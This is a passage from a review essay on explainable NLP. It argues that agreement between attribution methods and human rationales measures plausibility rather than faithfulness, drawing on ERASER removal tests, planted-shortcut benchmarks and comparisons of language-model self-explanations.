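The origin of the test rationales is also in some doubt. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets, but the appendix describes two people verifying a subset of rationales that a language model had produced (195 for SST-2 and 51 for CoLA). If the appendix is right, a language model wrote part of the standard, and the two people may have agreed partly because they started from the same draft.

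The paper does establish that attention weights contain information about human rationales that carries over between tasks. On CoLA, ExpNet selected about 44% of the words and found 71% of the marked ones, without training on any CoLA rationales. Its F1 was 0.468 ± 0.079, so even the low end of that range is above 0.355. ExpNet also processes 13.9 texts per second, compared with 1.07 for SHAP and 0.12 for LIME.

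By ROC area, which needs no cut-off, ExpNet came first only on SST-2. Mihaila acknowledges that some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain, so the paper doesn't establish that ExpNet ranks words better than all twelve attribution methods. Applying the same top-k rule to ExpNet's probabilities, with a k that fits the test rationales, would show how much of its lead in F1 comes from choosing better words.

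## What agreement with people shows about the classifier

ExpNet learned from human rationales, so its F1 shows how well it predicts which words people mark. It doesn't show whether those words led BERT to its decision. F1 has the same limit for attribution methods that never used human rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many authors don't clearly separate plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Their examples include the papers that introduced SHAP and hybrid documents. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, treats plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties that need separate tests.

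### From matching people to explaining the model

Written out in full, the argument from agreement to explanation goes like this:

1. People marked the tokens that are evidence for the label.
2. The attribution gives those tokens its highest scores.
3. The classifier relied on those tokens.
4. The attribution therefore shows what the classifier relied on.

Annotators supply the marks, and token F1 measures how well the attribution matches them. Neither the marks nor the score shows whether the classifier relied on the marked tokens. Researchers can't assume that it did, because they computed the attribution to find out. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

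High accuracy is a weak reason to think that a classifier uses the same evidence as people. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined was accurate but relied on message headers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

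A token F1 therefore depends on both the classifier and the attribution method:

| | Accurate attribution | Inaccurate attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the marked evidence | High F1 | Usually low F1 |
| Classifier relies on something else | Low F1 | Low or high F1 |

Even when the cut-off and the granularity of the marks don't limit the score, a low F1 doesn't show whether the classifier or the attribution method is at fault. A bad classifier can also get a high F1 if the attributions are inaccurate but match the human rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and who believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the program's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

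An explainer can get a high F1 without any access to the classifier. The word list in the toxic-span competition scored only about 6 points below the best team. Someone could present the word list's highlights as an explanation of any toxicity classifier, including one that labels posts at random, and the F1 would be the same.

### A classifier that relies on a planted cue

Suppose somebody puts the invented word "blick" into the first sentence of every negative review in the training data, and "dax" into the first sentence of every positive one. The classifier learns to use only these two words. In the film review, "blick" now replaces one word of the first sentence, and the classifier labels the review negative only because of "blick". An accurate attribution gives "blick" a high score and the other 99 tokens a score of 0. The annotator still marks the third sentence.

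| Selection | True positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate attribution, "blick" only | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accurate attribution, k = 25, ties broken at random | about 6 | 0.24 |
| Explainer A | 5 | 0.33 |
| Explainer B | 15 | 0.60 |

The accurate attribution ranks last. Its score improves with k = 25, but only because the selection then includes 24 random tokens that the classifier did not use. Ranking the attributions by the effect of deleting their words would reverse the order, because deleting "blick" removes the only word the classifier uses, while deleting A's five words does not change its output.

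Real classifiers produce similar cases. *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) describes a BERT classifier that wrongly labelled the sentence "You are a smart woman" misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48, and deleting any other word changed it by about 0.01 at most. SHAP gave "woman" a score of 0.78, by far the highest in the sentence, which exposed the classifier's bias. But the sentence contains no misogyny for an annotator to mark, so SHAP's F1 would be 0.

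Attanasio and colleagues call this explanation plausible because earlier research found the same bias in other classifiers. They also state that the human expectations in their study are their own. Their judgement therefore draws on knowledge about classifiers, which a human rationale does not record.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in ERASER

ERASER lets researchers compare agreement with people and faithfulness on the same classifier. DeYoung and colleagues measured faithfulness with two removal tests. If p(text) is the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label, then

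Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected tokens)

Sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selected tokens alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the selected tokens, and low sufficiency means those tokens alone were enough to produce it. The table gives averages over the five cut-offs from 1% to 50%.

| Dataset | Method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
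|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

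On the film reviews, the three methods rank in opposite orders on AUPRC and comprehensiveness. LIME agrees with people barely better than random scores do, yet deleting its top tokens has more than three times the effect of deleting random ones. On e-SNLI, LIME leads on every measure, and the methods rank in the same order on AUPRC and comprehensiveness.

The film reviews are more typical of the benchmark. Attention has the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets but the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. Choosing the method that agreed best with people would therefore usually have meant choosing the one whose top tokens mattered least to the classifier. On MultiRC and CoS-E, as on the film reviews, the ranking by comprehensiveness is the exact reverse of the ranking by AUPRC.

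Evidence Inference is the most extreme case, with an AUPRC for attention of 0.506, about 36 times the random score, but a comprehensiveness of −0.002, no better than for random tokens. The classifier was poor, with an F1 of 0.429, so it may have located the right passage without using it much. DeYoung and colleagues also suggest a general reason why attention misleads. The network mixes information from different tokens before it applies the attention weights, so a high weight at one token's position may reflect information from other tokens.

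Two things weaken the case against attention. First, attention's sufficiency on the film reviews is almost as good as LIME's, so the large difference appears in only one of the two tests. Second, LIME computes its scores by deleting words, which probably gives it an advantage when the test deletes words too.

Plausibility and faithfulness don't always conflict. For the transformer models in *DuTrust* (2021), a sentiment dataset built for testing explanations, LIME ranked first on plausibility, Integrated Gradients second and attention third, and the trend on faithfulness was roughly the same.

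### How human rationales do on removal tests

An attribution with a perfect F1 selects exactly the tokens that people marked, so it gets the same removal scores as the human rationale. If human rationales do badly on removal tests, perfect agreement with them can't guarantee a good score.

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales on six datasets with four types of model. They reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and limited both scores to the range from 0 to 1. RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, was the most accurate of the four, but its comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Its sufficiency was lower than that of logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler models, on five of the six datasets. More accurate models therefore don't necessarily rely more on the words people mark.

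Individual texts show several reasons for poor scores. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" down on it in the other, and the annotator marked those two words. Their comprehensiveness was 0.999, but their sufficiency was only 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency to the model, which hadn't learned that the two words contradict each other. For another text, a comment containing two personal attacks, they blame the annotator, who marked only one. The marked attack had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the unmarked attack was enough for the prediction.

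Human rationales can still contain information that a model could use. Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy on full texts with its accuracy on the marked words alone, with and without training on such shortened texts. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate on the marked words than on the full texts in at least one of these two conditions. The rationales worked well on FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, and poorly on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and a dataset of personal attacks.

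Two studies from 2025 found smaller and less reliable benefits. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp and colleagues found that training with human rationales helped some models on some tasks but not others. The study of cancer classifiers, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, added experts' rationales to the training data as extra examples, which improved accuracy less than adding more pathology reports did.

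Even a large benefit from training on rationales wouldn't show that an ordinary classifier relies on them. One model can learn from marked words while another, trained on the full unmarked texts, reaches the same labels in a different way.

### Studies that rank the methods differently

Atanasova and colleagues also measured both properties. For faithfulness, they masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with those that had the highest attributions, and computed the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. A small area means that performance fell quickly. These are the results for BERT, with the gradient methods combining values by vector length:

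| Method | e-SNLI: agreement (MAP) | e-SNLI: area after masking | Film reviews: agreement (MAP) | Film reviews: area after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.193 | 50.2 |
| Gradient | 0.615 | 38.0 | 0.188 | 49.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.091 | 69.0 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.168 | 65.8 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.127 | 59.0 |
| Random | 0.297 | 56.1 | 0.079 | 49.3 |

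On e-SNLI, the gradient methods agree best with people, and masking their top tokens does the most damage. LIME agrees with people less than occlusion does, but masking its top tokens does more damage. On the film reviews, gradient-times-input agrees with people more than twice as well as random scores do, yet masking its top tokens does no more damage than masking random ones. The masking results for the film reviews vary a lot between training runs, by about 9 points for the gradient methods, so small differences mean little. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and faithfulness are separate properties.

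Their overall preference for gradients conflicts with the study of misogyny classifiers, in which Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and Sampling-And-Occlusion, another method that alters the text, and consider gradient-based explanations inconsistent. One reason is that the two studies use different criteria. The misogyny classifier labelled "Ann is in the kitchen" misogynous but not "David is in the kitchen". SHAP gave "David" a negative score, correctly showing that the name counted against the label. The plain gradient couldn't show this because it gave every word a positive score. An attribution can find the important words, as the masking test requires, without showing whether they count for or against the label.

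The evidence also differs in size. Atanasova and colleagues averaged over whole test sets and five training runs, while the recommendation for misogyny classifiers is based on a few worked examples. In the ferret paper, Attanasio and colleagues compared methods on ten hateful posts from HateXplain. The plain gradient agreed best with people and SHAP was the most faithful, but ten posts are too few to be conclusive.

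### Explanations that language models extract themselves

A language model can explain its own decision when prompted to pick out the words that support its label. Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such self-explanations with human rationales and two attribution methods in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They have since updated the study with newer models. It now uses versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

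Agreement with people depended heavily on the task. On short English film-review sentences, Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour it had to find. On claims about climate change, it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but kappa among the human annotators themselves was only 0.36.

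Better classifiers also didn't necessarily agree more with people. Gemma 3 was the weakest classifier of forced-labour articles on average, yet it and Llama 3.1 agreed most with people on those articles. Brandl and Eberle asked for a rationale only after a correct answer, so even many wrong answers didn't lower a model's agreement.

They then masked the chosen words and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the alternative shrank. Masking words from the self-explanations had at least as much effect as masking words that people had marked, especially within the first 10% of masked tokens. The attribution methods were generally worse at finding the first few influential words.

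The comparison favours the self-explanations, though. Self-explanations and human rationales don't rank the words they select, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the masking order that affected the model most. For the attribution methods, they used the order given by each method's own ranking. Masking the self-explained words in random order had a much weaker effect. The result shows that self-explanations contain influential words, but not that the models can identify which of those words matter most.

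The highest attribution scores were often on formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, which lowers agreement with people. But Brandl and Eberle point out that the models' internal processing depends on such markers, so a high score for one isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Tests with a known answer

The planted word "blick" made the film review a hard case for human rationales, but it also allows a better test. Since the classifier uses only that word, a researcher can set it to 1 in the mask and every other token to 0. The accurate attribution then has an F1 of 1, and explainers A and B each have an F1 of 0.

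Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure. They enlarged three datasets by 20% each, adding examples in which planted tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single token. In a harder one, two tokens were both present and the label depended on their order.

Before scoring any attribution, the researchers checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without the planted examples had chance accuracy of 50%. On ordinary test texts, the models with the shortcut lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so a standard accuracy test would barely have revealed the shortcut.

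The score was precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens, so a method can get a perfect score by picking one or two correct words. The table gives SST-2 results for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
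| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

(For Integrated Gradients, the baseline is a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.)

For BERT, the length of the gradient works almost perfectly, and it also agreed well with people in Atanasova and colleagues' study. Choosing a method by its agreement with people would therefore have worked for BERT, but it would have worked badly for the LSTM. Atanasova and colleagues found that the gradient agreed with people better than LIME did on e-SNLI (0.502 against 0.429), but with an ordered pair, the gradient finds only about half of the planted tokens and LIME finds 85%. This comparison is rough because the two studies use different datasets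 and networks.

An attribution method that finds one planted token may also fail when there are two. On the LSTM for IMDB film reviews, gradient-times-input found the single token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token mattered only if another was present.

Tests with planted cues also have limits. Bastings and colleagues used only shortcuts of one or two tokens, and each result comes from a single trained model. A method that can find an invented word that decides the label by itself may do worse when the decision depends on many ordinary words.

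Models that predict only from selected text offer another known target. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, RNP selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of beer reviews after the longest training on opening sentences. Its precision was very low against the human labels for smell, but would have been about 80% against a mask of the opening sentence. Using both comparisons would show that RNP's selections reflected the evidence it had learned to use, even though that evidence was wrong.

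For such models, agreement with people does show something about the classifier, because the predictor never receives the unselected words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat the models' selections as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want a test, since they regard built-in interpretability as a claim that researchers must verify.

### Problems with removal tests

Ordinary classifiers have no planted cue, so researchers usually use removal tests instead. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) gives these tests some support. It checked how often six measures scored a relatively faithful explanation above a random one, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. But distinguishing faithful explanations from random ones is a weak requirement, and removal tests can go wrong in several ways.

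Deleting words produces texts unlike those the classifier learned from, so a drop in confidence may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing evidence. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on shortened texts, its accuracy on them rose on four of the six datasets. The gain was significant on e-SNLI, so at least part of the earlier loss there came from unfamiliar inputs.

A classifier's default answer can also distort the scores. In the dataset of personal attacks, RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. One harmless comment had no marked words at all, yet this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference:

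Null difference = p(full text) − p(empty text)

The null difference here is 1 − 0.971, or 0.029. Dividing comprehensiveness by it gives the share of the largest expected drop that a deletion caused. Rescaling sufficiency so that an empty rationale gets 0 removes the misleading score. Even the corrected scores changed during training after accuracy had settled, so small differences between methods may not last.

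Redundant evidence causes a different error. Suppose a classifier gives the original film review a 0.97 probability of being negative, and uses both the tedious jokes in the third sentence and the forgettable music in the fourth. If either sentence alone is enough for 0.95, deleting the third lowers the probability by only 0.02. The third sentence would then appear to hardly matter, although the classifier used it. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, removal tests assume that each part of a text contributes independently, which is false here.

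Faithfulness tests can also give conflicting results. For "Great movie for a great nap!", one version of Integrated Gradients had the highest correlation with the effects of deleting words one at a time (0.52), ahead of SHAP (0.43). But this version of Integrated Gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.00, against 0.41 for SHAP. It gave all seven tokens negative scores, and Attanasio and colleagues discard tokens with negative scores before the comprehensiveness test, so there was nothing to delete.

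These problems mean that a poor removal score alone is weak grounds for rejecting an attribution, and that planted cues are the more convincing test where researchers can retrain the model. They do not make human agreement a measure of faithfulness.

### When agreement with people is the right measure

Some highlights are meant to help people check a label. A moderator who has to confirm that a post is hateful needs to find the offending words quickly, and a reader can check the film review's label by looking at the third sentence. The highlights help both of them even if the classifier relied on something else. Precision and recall against human rationales directly test whether the highlighted words support the label.

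Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful without being faithful. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to distrust the punctuation highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the classifier works. For a tool that helps people make decisions, the final measure is still how well they perform the task.

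Convincing highlights can also do harm, because if a system always finds the most persuasive words for whatever label the classifier chose, the classifier's mistakes will look justified too. A later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), uses similar reasoning to argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. A test of whether highlights help people check decisions should therefore include texts the classifier got wrong, and compare how many of those errors people catch with and without the highlights.
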